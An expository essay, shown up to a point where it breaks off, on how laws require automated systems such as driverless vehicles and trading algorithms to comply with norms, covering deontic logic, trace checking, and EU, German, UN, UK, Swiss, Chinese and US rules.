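# Legal requirements that AI systems comply with norms, and what they ask of agent design

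## Norms, agents and rules a machine can check

Most legal rules about conduct developed when only people could do the things the rules cover. Now cars drive themselves on public roads, programs trade on financial markets, and robots help look after sick people. Some legislators have responded with a new kind of requirement: the automated system itself must behave lawfully, and the company behind it must show that it does. Working out how to meet such a requirement takes law, logic and computer science, particularly the study of agents, which are programs or robots that perceive their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal.

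The AI-and-law researcher Henry Prakken argues in *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law* (2016) that when a machine acts on its own, legal rules no longer steer human behaviour directly, because no human is acting. A person or company may still be legally liable for a breach or harm, and so needs the machine to behave in a way that keeps them within the law. This need arises whether or not the law ever holds machines themselves responsible.

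In this literature, a rule is usually called a "norm". A norm either requires, forbids or permits an action, or defines what counts as what in law. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives an example of the second kind, in which taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it unless the person is the manager. Such norms are easy to overlook, but a speed limit for built-up areas binds nobody until another rule defines which roads count as built-up.

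### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, has a compact notation for the norms that direct conduct. Let p be a statement about what happens, say "the car goes faster than 50 km/h". Then Op means that p is obligatory, Fp that p is forbidden, and Pp that p is permitted. With ¬ for "not" and ↔ for "amounts to the same as", these equivalences connect them:

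Fp ↔ O¬p

Op ↔ F¬p

Pp ↔ ¬O¬p

A prohibition on p is an obligation of not-p. A ban on driving faster than 50 km/h is a duty to stay at or below 50 km/h, and a duty to stop at a red light is a ban on failing to stop. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright showed that the translation works even for norms that combine several acts. An order to close the window or leave the door open is the same as a ban on leaving the window open while closing the door. A program that can handle obligations can therefore also handle prohibitions, by treating each one as an obligation of the negated condition.

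Permission is more contentious. The equivalence Pp ↔ ¬O¬p makes an act permitted whenever nothing forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this definition to medieval thought and treats it as natural, though open to challenge. Von Wright at first accepted it but later changed his mind. He argued that lawgivers never consider most of the things people might do, and new kinds of act keep appearing, so an act no authority has thought about differs from one an authority has expressly allowed (a strong permission).

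Police in California stopped a self-driving Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car at 25 mph on such roads for safety, but California prohibits driving so slowly as to impede normal traffic. Prakken, in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), used the case to show that a speed limit arguably prohibits driving faster without permitting every speed up to the limit. A lower speed is permitted only if no other norm forbids it, and in this case the rule against impeding traffic did.

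Logicians modelled obligation on necessity, but the rule that whatever is necessary is true has no counterpart for obligation. People break their duties, so Op ("p is obligatory") does not imply p. Checking conduct against norms is useful only because norms can be broken.

### Who owes the duty

In von Wright's analysis, an order, ban or permission that somebody issues has six components. For a 50 km/h limit, the character might be "must not", the content is driving faster than 50 km/h, and the condition of application is that one is driving on the stretch of road in question. The authority is the body that set the limit, and the occasion is any time while the limit is in force. The subject, more commonly called the "addressee", is the person the norm addresses, here the driver.

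With a human driver, the addressee is also the one whose conduct a court would examine. With a driverless car, the addressee can be someone else. Suppose a statute says that a manufacturer must ensure that its vehicles never exceed the speed limit when they drive themselves. This rule is the norm and the manufacturer is its addressee, but whether the manufacturer has complied depends on the vehicle's conduct. If the car exceeds the limit by driving at 53 km/h, the manufacturer has breached a duty but the car has not, because the car never owed one.

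Even in ordinary cases, one party can owe a duty that another party's movements fulfil. Von Wright imagined a captain who orders his passengers, as a group, to see to it that one of them leaves an overloaded boat. The group owes the duty, and one passenger fulfils it by stepping ashore.

Computer scientists often treat the two roles as one. For example, *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists the addressee among the properties of a norm, and its addressees are software agents or the roles they play. This is harmless as a way of organising software, but it does not determine who has which legal obligations.

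Dutch traffic law, for example, requires drivers to keep to the right as much as possible. When a car drives itself, "the driver" might be the person behind the steering wheel, the vehicle or its manufacturer, and lawyers have to decide which before they can say who committed an offence. Prakken pointed out that engineers do not have to wait for that decision, because the car should keep right whoever the driver is.

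### Checking a speed limit against a log

A norm is machine-checkable if it is worded precisely enough for a program to decide, from a record of a system's conduct, whether the system complied. This record, called a trace, is a time-ordered log of what the system perceived and did.

For example, a car has a speed limit of 50 km/h and a log of three speed readings. The norm forbids any speed v above 50. Forbidding something is equivalent to requiring that it not happen, so the norm requires v ≤ 50 at every reading. The program goes through the log in order and compares each reading with the limit once.

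| Reading | Logged speed (km/h) | v ≤ 50? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | yes |
| 2 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 53 | no: breach |

The reading of 50 passes, since the limit forbids only speeds above it. The reading of 53 is a breach, and nothing that the car does afterwards can reverse the verdict, because a duty to stay *always* at or below 50 fails for good once a single reading fails. (Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a time limit, gives this "always" an exact meaning.)

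The arithmetic is correct, but whether the law was breached depends on several things the program did not check.

The sensor is one source of error. If the speedometer can be off by 4 km/h either way, the logged 53 may have been a lawful 49, and the logged 48 may have been an unlawful 52. The log also contains nothing about the speed between readings. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) deals with a related problem, in which a monitor observes only some of the agents' actions and has to infer the others. Such inference helps, but it can also be wrong. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) proposes a digital model of a building that would check the commands of the AI agents running it. Somebody would have to audit this checker too, because, as Ghoroghi concedes, it is itself open to calibration error and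 sensor drift.

The limit of 50 km/h was also an input, and setting it took some legal reasoning about a particular road on a particular day. In the Netherlands, traffic signs take priority over general traffic rules, temporary signs take priority over permanent ones, and the lowest maximum speed applies when several conflict. If roadworks had brought a temporary sign for 30 km/h, all three readings would have been breaches, and a car relying on last month's map would have had no record of the sign.

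Dutch law has a general principle that allows a breach of a criminal provision when the breach is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. Prakken's example is slight speeding, or driving safely through a red light, to get a wounded person to hospital in time. A list of speeds doesn't show whether this exception applies. A programmer can add an "unless there is an emergency" clause, but if the data doesn't record the emergency, the program will proceed as though there were none.

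So whether a machine can check a norm depends on the record as much as on the wording. Some norms can't be checked by machine even with a perfect record. For example, the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road. Even if a system logged every movement of a car to the centimetre, it would have no threshold to compare the log against, because "danger" has no defined threshold. Lawyers call this open texture, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how the word applies to new cases.

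### Speed governors and speed cameras

Checking a log can reveal a breach after it has occurred, but does not prevent it. Researchers on multi-agent systems, which are groups of interacting software agents, distinguish two methods of preventing breaches. Regimentation makes the forbidden action impossible, as a speed governor does by limiting the engine so that the car cannot exceed a set speed. Enforcement leaves the action possible, detects it and attaches consequences to it, as a speed camera does by photographing a speeding car and setting a fine in motion. In the notation above, a perfect governor ensures by design that p is true whenever Op is.

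Regimentation, which makes violations impossible, is often the better choice for a simple machine, but it causes problems when an agent has good reason to break a norm. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions for software agents, sets regimentation aside partly because an agent sometimes ought not to follow the norm. Its example is again a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Regimentation is also hard to achieve. A governor that only cuts engine power will not hold a car back on a steep descent, and it is hard to imagine a device that would make "causing danger" impossible. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues complained in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (2007) that most systems claiming to regulate agents through explicit norms in fact just constrained their behaviour, which severely reduced the agents' autonomy.

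A governor needs the same inputs as the checking program, a reliable sensor and the right limit for the road, but its errors take effect immediately. A motorist wrongly fined because a camera misread their speed can contest the fine later, whereas a governor with the wrong limit holds the car to 50 on a motorway before the driver can appeal.

Enforcement has the opposite weakness because it comes after the violation, and a fine does not undo a collision. But it also produces evidence about the norms, which a system that cannot break them does not provide. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervisor that logs which norms the agents obey or break, and in what circumstances, and uses the log to decide whether to revise the norms.

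Ghoroghi observes that sanctions work on software agents only to the extent that the agents value what the sanctioning institution controls. A human driver slows down to avoid a fine, but a car's software has no money to lose. A penalty changes the software's behaviour only if the designer builds it into the way the software chooses, or if it falls on the manufacturer, who then rewrites the software.

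*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) distinguishes between enforcement of norms by a single authority, by other agents acting as police, and by the agent itself. Self-enforcement requires the agent to have some understanding of the norms.

### What makes an agent normative

A normative agent is an artificial agent that represents norms explicitly and uses them to choose its actions. A normative car, for example, would store a statement that driving faster than 50 km/h is forbidden on a given road, separately from the information about how fast the car can go. Its planner would consult that statement when comparing possible actions. The car with a governor neither represents norms nor uses them. Its journey-planning software treats 50 km/h as the car's top speed, as it would if the engine were weak. A car that stored the traffic code only to display it to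 passengers would represent norms without using them to choose its actions, so it would not qualify either.

Because the rule is stated separately from the planner, an engineer can change it when the limit drops to 30 and leave the planner alone. The agent can also register that an action would break a rule and take it anyway, for instance because every alternative is worse. Prakken thinks that autonomous systems will sometimes have to do this. His examples include a car that passes a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden and nothing is coming the other way. He calls the behaviour of these systems "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", because legal rules are only one influence on it, alongside social conventions, the purpose of the trip and common sense. A normative agent may well break more rules than a merely constrained one, because "normative" describes how an agent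 chooses its actions and doesn't imply that it behaves well.

Google's self-driving car project reported in 2016 that it gave its cars basic abilities to detect other road users and then a great deal of practice, rather than teaching them specific responses. A car trained this way might keep to every speed limit without containing a statement of any of them, so it would not be a normative agent by the definition. Mixed designs are harder to classify. Alcaraz pairs an agent that learns by trial and error with a supervisor that reasons explicitly about norms and reports violations back to the learner. The pair arguably qualifies as a normative agent, but the learner alone probably does not.

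A court with a trace in front of it judges what the vehicle did, and a trace of 48, 49 and 50 km/h looks the same whether a governor, a trained network or a reasoning agent produced it. Prakken accepts that what counts is that the machine generates legally acceptable behaviour, and that if something goes wrong, a log file may be enough to explain it. But he also argues, in his study of Dutch traffic law, that designers need a formal statement of the law even for a car that never reasons with it, because whether a manoeuvre is lawful often depends on how several rules rank against one another, and people cannot reliably work that out rule by rule. This is an argument for designers to use explicit norms. It is much less clear whether a legal demand for lawful conduct gives anyone a reason to build agents that represent norms themselves.

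## Laws that make driverless vehicles obey traffic rules

Legislators wrote traffic codes for drivers, so when a vehicle has no driver, nobody owes the duties in those codes, although other road users still rely on them. The usual solution has been to make compliance with the driver's duties a condition for approving the vehicle.

The clearest example is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Under point 1.3 of Annex II, the automated driving system (ADS) "shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation". An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated operating conditions, such as a few named streets in daylight without snow. The consolidated version of 24 March 2026 incorporates an amendment, the European Commission's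 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which did not change Annex II, so the wording is the same as in 2022.

The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive within a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves in a car park. EU law has so far let manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year under this scheme. The 2026 amendment adds detailed requirements for self-parking vehicles so that the EU can lift the cap for them first.

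### A traffic code inside a product specification

In the EU, a public authority must examine and approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. This procedure, called type approval, explains why point 1.3 is addressed to the manufacturer even though its grammatical subject is the ADS. An ADS cannot apply for a certificate or lose one, so the manufacturer applies, declares that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its lifetime.

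Point 1.3 relies on the traffic rules of whichever country the vehicle drives in. When a national parliament changes its traffic code, it therefore also changes what the vehicle must do, even if the EU regulation stays the same. The manufacturer must have processes for keeping the system compliant throughout its life. Traffic rules also differ between countries that share one approval system, so the approval certificate has an addendum listing the member states and specific areas, such as a single city, for which the manufacturer has declared that the ADS was assessed against local traffic rules.

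The borrowed traffic rules contain vague terms. For a few of them, the European Commission set numbers that apply where traffic law has nothing more specific. Some of these numbers let a program measure whether an automated vehicle gives way when it turns across or into traffic that has priority. The other vehicles should not have to slow down, but if heavy traffic makes that impractical, the automated vehicle must leave them enough time to react within 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than 3 m/s².

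The most exact requirement concerns collisions with road users who cut in. The regulation uses the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed. The ADS must avoid the collision whenever this time, measured at the moment of the cut-in, is greater than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the automated vehicle is closing on the other road user, β is its maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it needs to start emergency braking, and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force. The first term is based on the braking distance: reducing the closing speed from v to zero at a constant deceleration β uses up a gap of v²/(2β), which would take v/(2β) seconds to cover at speed v. The other terms add the delay before braking begins and half the time the brakes take to reach full force.

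For a vehicle with seated, belted passengers, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. Suppose a car moves into the lane while driving 50 km/h slower than the automated vehicle. The closing speed is 13.9 m/s, so the threshold is 13.9/12 + 0.1 + 0.15, or about 1.41 seconds. If the car cuts in 1.5 seconds before the two would collide, the ADS must avoid hitting it. If it cuts in 1.2 seconds before, a collision would not by itself breach this requirement. The formula applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. A bus with standing passengers cannot brake as sharply without throwing them over, so its threshold at the same closing speed is 3.05 seconds.

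The regulation does not list or rank the traffic rules, and point 1.3 makes no exception for cases where breaking one would be sensible. Other points in the same annex require the ADS to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic and to give the protection of human life the highest priority. An engineer has to work out what the ADS should do when these requirements conflict with a traffic rule, such as the rule against crossing a solid white line.

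### Showing the authority that the vehicle complies

Manufacturers prove compliance through both documentation and road tests. The manufacturer must document how it verified that the system obeys traffic rules, including the methods, the results and the uncertainty of those results. A separate safety analysis must cover how the system makes driving decisions that comply with national traffic rules. The authority spot-checks this material to establish that the argument is understandable and logical, and that the manufacturer has built what it describes.

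The authority must also conduct or witness driving tests. One group covers national traffic rules and takes place on real roads. The vehicle meets changing speed limit signs, traffic lights, an officer giving a stop signal, pedestrian and cycle crossings, roadworks with temporary signs and cones, and motorway entries, exits and toll stations, where these fall within its operating conditions. Each test must run at least once with no vehicle in front, and again with a car and a motorcycle as the lead vehicle or other traffic. The 2026 amendment adds tests for self-parking vehicles, in which another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time and the system must respect the right of way.

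Simulation can supplement these tests but cannot replace them. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulated results match those of physical tests, and document where they might not.

These checks are a reasonable way to find out whether a vehicle generally obeys traffic law, but they cannot establish that it always does. The required scenarios cover a small part of any traffic code, and the vehicle will meet combinations that nobody tested. For those, the regulation relies on the manufacturer to demonstrate, to the authority's satisfaction, that the vehicle remains under safe control. But a vehicle under safe control can still break a rule, for example by stopping for two minutes on an empty road where stopping is forbidden.

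The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify doing so. The regulation gives no corresponding figure for running red lights or speeding, because point 1.3, as worded, allows no violations.

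The authority also examines the manufacturer, which needs a certificate for its safety management system, meaning the processes, training and tools it uses to manage safety from design to decommissioning. The certificate lasts at most three years. During that time the manufacturer must arrange periodic independent internal audits, for example every two years, and the authority can check at any time whether the processes are still in place. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer does not address immediately, and the vehicle can then lose its approval. Since March 2026 the manufacturer has also had to involve every organisation that helps develop, build or deploy its ADS. The earlier text mentioned only suppliers.

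### What the vehicle has to record

The ADS does not have to record every breach of the traffic rules, although it must obey all of them. The European Commission lists 17 occurrences that the ADS must record, including its activation, the start and end of emergency operation, a detected collision, a failure, and the start of a manoeuvre to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. For each one, the system stores what happened, the reason where appropriate, the date, the time to within a second, the position and the software version. The list does not include exceeding a speed limit or passing a red light.

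A driverless car that runs a red light at an empty junction, without emergency braking or a collision, therefore doesn't have to record anything. The car must store the start of an ordinary lane change only if an emergency, a collision, an aborted lane change or a crash-recorder trigger follows within 30 seconds. The simple check of logged speeds against a limit would not work on this record, because the required entries don't include speeds. A separate crash recorder captures data around an impact, so it doesn't help detect speeding when there is no collision.

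The recommended storage is 2,500 time-stamped entries for six months of use, or about 14 a day. It is meant for recording accidents and malfunctions, and seems adequate for that. Manufacturers may log far more for their own use, and most presumably do, since it is hard to develop a self-driving vehicle without detailed logs.

After a vehicle is sold, the manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any collision in which someone needed medical help, an airbag went off or the damage exceeded a threshold. It has a month to report certain other problems, such as the system operating outside its stated conditions or failing to reach a safe stop when it needed to. Each year it reports on the full list of occurrences, which does not mention traffic violations either. However, the annual report must also demonstrate that the ADS meets the regulation's performance requirements, including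 the requirement in point 1.3 to obey traffic law. The regulation does not prescribe which data the manufacturer should use to show this.

### Stopping when there is no lawful way forward

A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The EU regulation requires the automated driving system (ADS) to bring the vehicle into this state when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions or when a failure prevents it from driving, and to aim to do so after an accident. Passengers can also request a stop. The vehicle should brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe, stop in the safest possible place, and signal to others what it is doing, for instance with its hazard lights. It may set off again only after the system's own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone.

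Germany's Road Traffic Act adds a trigger that, unlike these, concerns the law. Section 1e, which the German parliament inserted in 2021 for vehicles without a driver, requires equipment that automatically puts the vehicle into a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking road traffic law.

If a delivery lorry has broken down in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle, most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go round it. A driverless vehicle under section 1e must stop, propose possible manoeuvres to a technical supervisor, who may be miles away, and send the data needed to judge them. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre. If the supervisor instead orders one that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

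The vehicle therefore has to detect that every way forward breaks a rule, but not decide when breaking one is justified. Detection is still demanding. A vehicle that fails to detect the solid line will drive round the lorry without requesting approval. Prakken's argument that autonomous vehicles sometimes ought to break a traffic rule still applies under this scheme, but a human has to approve the manoeuvre.

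The EU regulation allows a similar arrangement. An operator on board may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is standing still, and a remote operator may do the same if it is safe. Neither operator drives the vehicle. German law expressly makes the prospect of an unlawful manoeuvre a reason to stop, whereas the EU regulation requires compliance and leaves the manufacturer to decide how to achieve it.

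Frequent stopping is also a problem, because a stopped vehicle obstructs the traffic behind it and may itself be breaking a rule. The EU driving tests check for this and list blocking a lane by stopping too often as an example of disrupting traffic, so a design that stops at the slightest legal doubt would probably fail them.

Germany had already begun to move the driver's duties into the vehicle in 2017 with section 1a of the same Act, which covers cars that drive themselves while a person remains at the wheel. While the equipment is in control, it must be able to comply with the traffic rules directed at whoever drives a vehicle. The person who switches the system on still counts as the driver. Section 1e repeats the requirement for vehicles that have no driver. Because the requirement identifies the rules by their original addressee, the driver, it covers rules about how to drive but not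 rules about other matters, such as carrying a licence.

Both German sections concern what the equipment can do, whereas the EU regulation concerns what the ADS does. On a literal reading, a vehicle that can comply but fails once through a one-off error would satisfy the German text but not the EU regulation. I doubt an approval authority would rely on this distinction, since it infers ability from how the vehicle behaves anyway.

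### The safety case in the two UN instruments

Vehicle makers sell across borders, so much of vehicle regulation comes from a UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). At its session of 22–26 June 2026, WP.29 dealt with two instruments on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. There are two because countries control vehicles differently. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles without an authority's prior approval.

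Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. In its notification of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, at the end of January 2027. For GTR No. 26, each party to the 1998 agreement instead decides through its own domestic process whether to take the text into national law.

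Both UN instruments require the ADS to comply with traffic laws, avoid collisions and manage the handover between automated and manual control, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials". This requirement resembles the EU's point 1.3, but the UN instruments put more weight on the manufacturer's argument for its claims.

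That argument is the safety case, a structured set of claims, supported by reasoning and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer might claim that its vehicle keeps to speed limits throughout a particular city. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the map is up to date, that the cameras read temporary signs, and that the planner treats the lower of two conflicting limits as binding. Each would need evidence, such as test results for sign recognition in rain and at night. This structure helps a reviewer find gaps. If nobody tested signs partly hidden by branches, the claim about the cameras lacks support, and so does the overall claim about speed limits.

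*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the draft GTR and explains that the manufacturer has to show that any remaining risk is below the threshold of "unreasonable risk". The draft includes general requirements, for example that the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision, but no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the two drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

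The argument for requiring a safety case is that no list of tests could cover everything a vehicle might meet in every country, and a manufacturer can tune a vehicle to a published test. A safety case must also cover untested situations. The argument against it is that the manufacturer wants to sell the vehicle, and the value of its safety case depends on who reviews it. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the same safety case, but not about whether a car stopped within 20 metres. According to Inside Global Tech, the reviewer is the approval authority under Regulation No. 185 or a designated assessor under the GTR, depending on the jurisdiction.

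Two further requirements are meant to keep the safety case accurate. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, with periodic independent audits, that covers the vehicle from development through use on the road. It must also monitor its vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its account of the hazards. If the safety case assumes that the cameras read nearly all temporary signs, but vehicles on the road miss one in ten, this monitoring should reveal the error. The vehicles must also carry a data storage system, protected against manipulation, from which investigators can retrieve records in standard formats.

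Both instruments require the manufacturer to demonstrate that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is hard to apply to traffic rules because careful drivers do break some of them, for example by edging over a white line to give a cyclist room.

Some basic terms are also still undecided. At a meeting in May 2026, experts discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the matter to a later meeting. The definition is a norm of the "what counts as what" kind, and every duty towards other road users depends on it. GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, has also submitted a guidance document on both instruments for the November 2026 session. GlobalAutoRegs lists the structure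 of the safety case among the document's subjects.

### "Legally" in the United Kingdom and approved routes in Switzerland

Of these laws, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most explicit that vehicles need not comply perfectly. A vehicle can obtain authorisation as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". It travels legally if it does so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". An infraction is, roughly, anything the vehicle does that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control.

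Suppose that an automated car misreads one temporary speed sign in every 100,000 and drives too fast until the next sign. Each time, it breaches the traffic rules, so under the wording of the EU regulation the system has failed to comply. Under the British Act, passing the test for authorisation depends on whether a rate of one in 100,000 is acceptable, and a single breach does not decide this. The answer may depend on how much too fast the car goes and where.

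The Act leaves much of the standard to a statement of safety principles, which the Secretary of State must prepare and assessors must take into account. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety in Great Britain overall. The Department for Transport held a call for evidence on the statement in summer 2025 and planned to have the whole regime operating in the second half of 2027. Until a statement takes effect, "acceptably low" has no official measure. Even then, safety and obeying traffic rules remain separate requirements, since a car could be safer than any human driver and still regularly park illegally.

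This definition seems to me to describe more accurately what any authority can verify. No amount of testing can guarantee that a vehicle will never break a rule, and even an approval under point 1.3 rests on what the authority infers from a finite number of tests. When an error is known, a British manufacturer can argue that its error rate is acceptable, while a manufacturer under the EU text can only promise to fix the fault.

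Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving, in force since 1 March 2025, places more emphasis on where a vehicle drives. It permits three uses: motorway systems with a driver who must be ready to take over, driverless vehicles on officially approved routes, and automated parking in designated car parks. The cantons approve the routes, and an operator in a control centre must monitor the driverless vehicles. An EU approval certificate also ties compliance to particular areas, but the manufacturer declares those areas. Route approval lets a public authority examine the actual junctions and signs, which is a much smaller task than dealing with all of Swiss traffic law.

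### Detailed criteria in China and objective standards in the United States

China has a test method that assesses 12 driving tasks against 398 criteria. The country's pilot scheme for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over, has used this method. Because the criteria are listed, manufacturers know what assessors will check, and vehicles can be compared point by point. But a vehicle can meet every criterion and still break a traffic rule that the list omits, so the protection depends on how well the criteria reflect traffic law.

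China also prefers more detail in its approach to the UN's draft GTR. At a working party meeting in January 2026, the Chinese representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions to fit China's regulatory system (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

In the United States, traffic rules are mostly state law, while the federal government regulates how vehicles are built. When *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* appeared in March 2026, there was no federal regulation comparable to the EU's. In January, the federal vehicle safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had asked for public comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR). Its questions covered technical feasibility, conflicts with existing federal standards and effects on innovation. NHTSA said in *Proposal for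 a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the comments would inform the US position, including how it might relate to future domestic action.

Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither in the usual sense. The same requirement would apply to any safety standard that comes out of the 2026 federal rulemaking on how automated vehicles behave on the road. It would be hard for such a standard simply to require vehicles to obey traffic law, because traffic law consists of dozens of state codes full of words like "reasonable" and "prudent". Regulators would have to choose particular behaviours and specify how to measure them, which would bring the American approach closer to the Chinese criteria than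 to the UN safety case. Congress may also change the framework. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over these vehicles and replace the present state-by-state rules with a federal scheme.

### Strict compliance, acceptable risk and sound process

These provisions differ most in what a manufacturer has to prove. Some require the vehicle to obey the rules without qualification, some allow a level of risk, and others require the company to have sound processes. A single law can contain all three kinds.

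| Provision | What the manufacturer has to show | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, Annex II, point 1.3 | The ADS complies with national traffic rules | Strict compliance |
| German Road Traffic Act, sections 1a and 1e | The equipment is able to comply and, without a driver, stops if it could continue only unlawfully | Strict compliance |
| Chinese test method | The vehicle's driving meets the listed criteria | Strict compliance, as far as the list reaches |
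| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The risk of traffic infractions is acceptably low | Acceptable risk |
| Safety case under the UN instruments | The remaining risk is not unreasonable | Acceptable risk |
| Safety management systems in the EU and UN rules | The company has working, audited procedures | Sound process |

The table simplifies the UN instruments, which also contain a plain requirement to comply with traffic laws. The Swiss route approvals do not fit any of the rows because they limit where a vehicle may drive without setting a standard for how well it must behave there.

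Strict compliance is the hardest standard to design for, because every manoeuvre has to be lawful and the vehicle may need to recognise when no lawful manoeuvre is available. An acceptable-risk standard allows errors, but someone has to count them, which requires defining each infraction clearly enough to identify it in a record of the drive. Process requirements don't require anyone to specify the traffic rules. A company could have excellent audits, full training records and prompt incident reports and still sell a car that applies the rules for roundabouts incorrectly, at least until the first incident reports revealed the fault.

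## Compliance requirements for trading algorithms, drones, ships, weapons and general AI

Different bodies wrote the laws that govern automated systems outside road traffic, at different times and to address different dangers. This section compares these laws by who owes the duty, what conduct it requires, when someone checks that conduct, and what record remains. It starts with trading law because that law requires firms to run automatic checks on every order before it reaches the market.

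### Price and value limits on trading orders

A trading algorithm sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, without a person choosing it. It can repeat a mistake very quickly. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's explanation of its market access rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier with no checks, a practice known as "naked access".

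The rule, 15c3-5, ended that practice. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with market access to have controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, if its price or size is outside appropriate limits, or if it looks like a duplicate. The controls must also block orders in securities that the customer may not trade. The duty applies even when a customer's algorithm produced the order. The broker must keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control. However, it may assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer, while remaining responsible for them.

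The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and thresholds that are "appropriate", but it sets no price or value limits. No program could decide from a log of orders whether a broker had met that standard. To meet it, however, the broker has to pick numbers and program them. The broker's open-textured duty therefore leads it to write a machine-checkable norm for the algorithm.

The EU's counterpart, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), applies to investment firms and lists the checks individually. A price collar blocks orders priced too far from a set range. Other limits cap an order's value and volume, and the number of messages the firm sends to the market. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle disables the strategy until a designated staff member switches it back on. Trading venues must also run price, value and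 volume checks, under a companion regulation whose text is in the FCA Handbook's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*.

Suppose a share trades at €20, and a firm has set a price collar of 5% either side and a maximum order value of €500,000. With r for the reference price, p for the price of the order and q for the number of shares, the order may go to the market only if

|p − r| / r ≤ 0.05 and p × q ≤ 500,000

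The firm's algorithm tries to buy 30,000 shares at €20.40. The price is 2% above the reference, so the order passes the collar, but the system blocks it because its value, €612,000, exceeds the value limit. Later a misplaced decimal point makes the algorithm try to buy 2,000 shares at €204. The order's €408,000 value is within the limit, but the collar stops it because the price is more than ten times the reference.

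Algorithms often split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. Three child orders of 10,000 shares at €20.40 would each be worth €204,000 and pass, though together they make up the order that the system has just blocked. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, expects firms to apply the limits to the parent order as well as to each child, and to check the running total of the children in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

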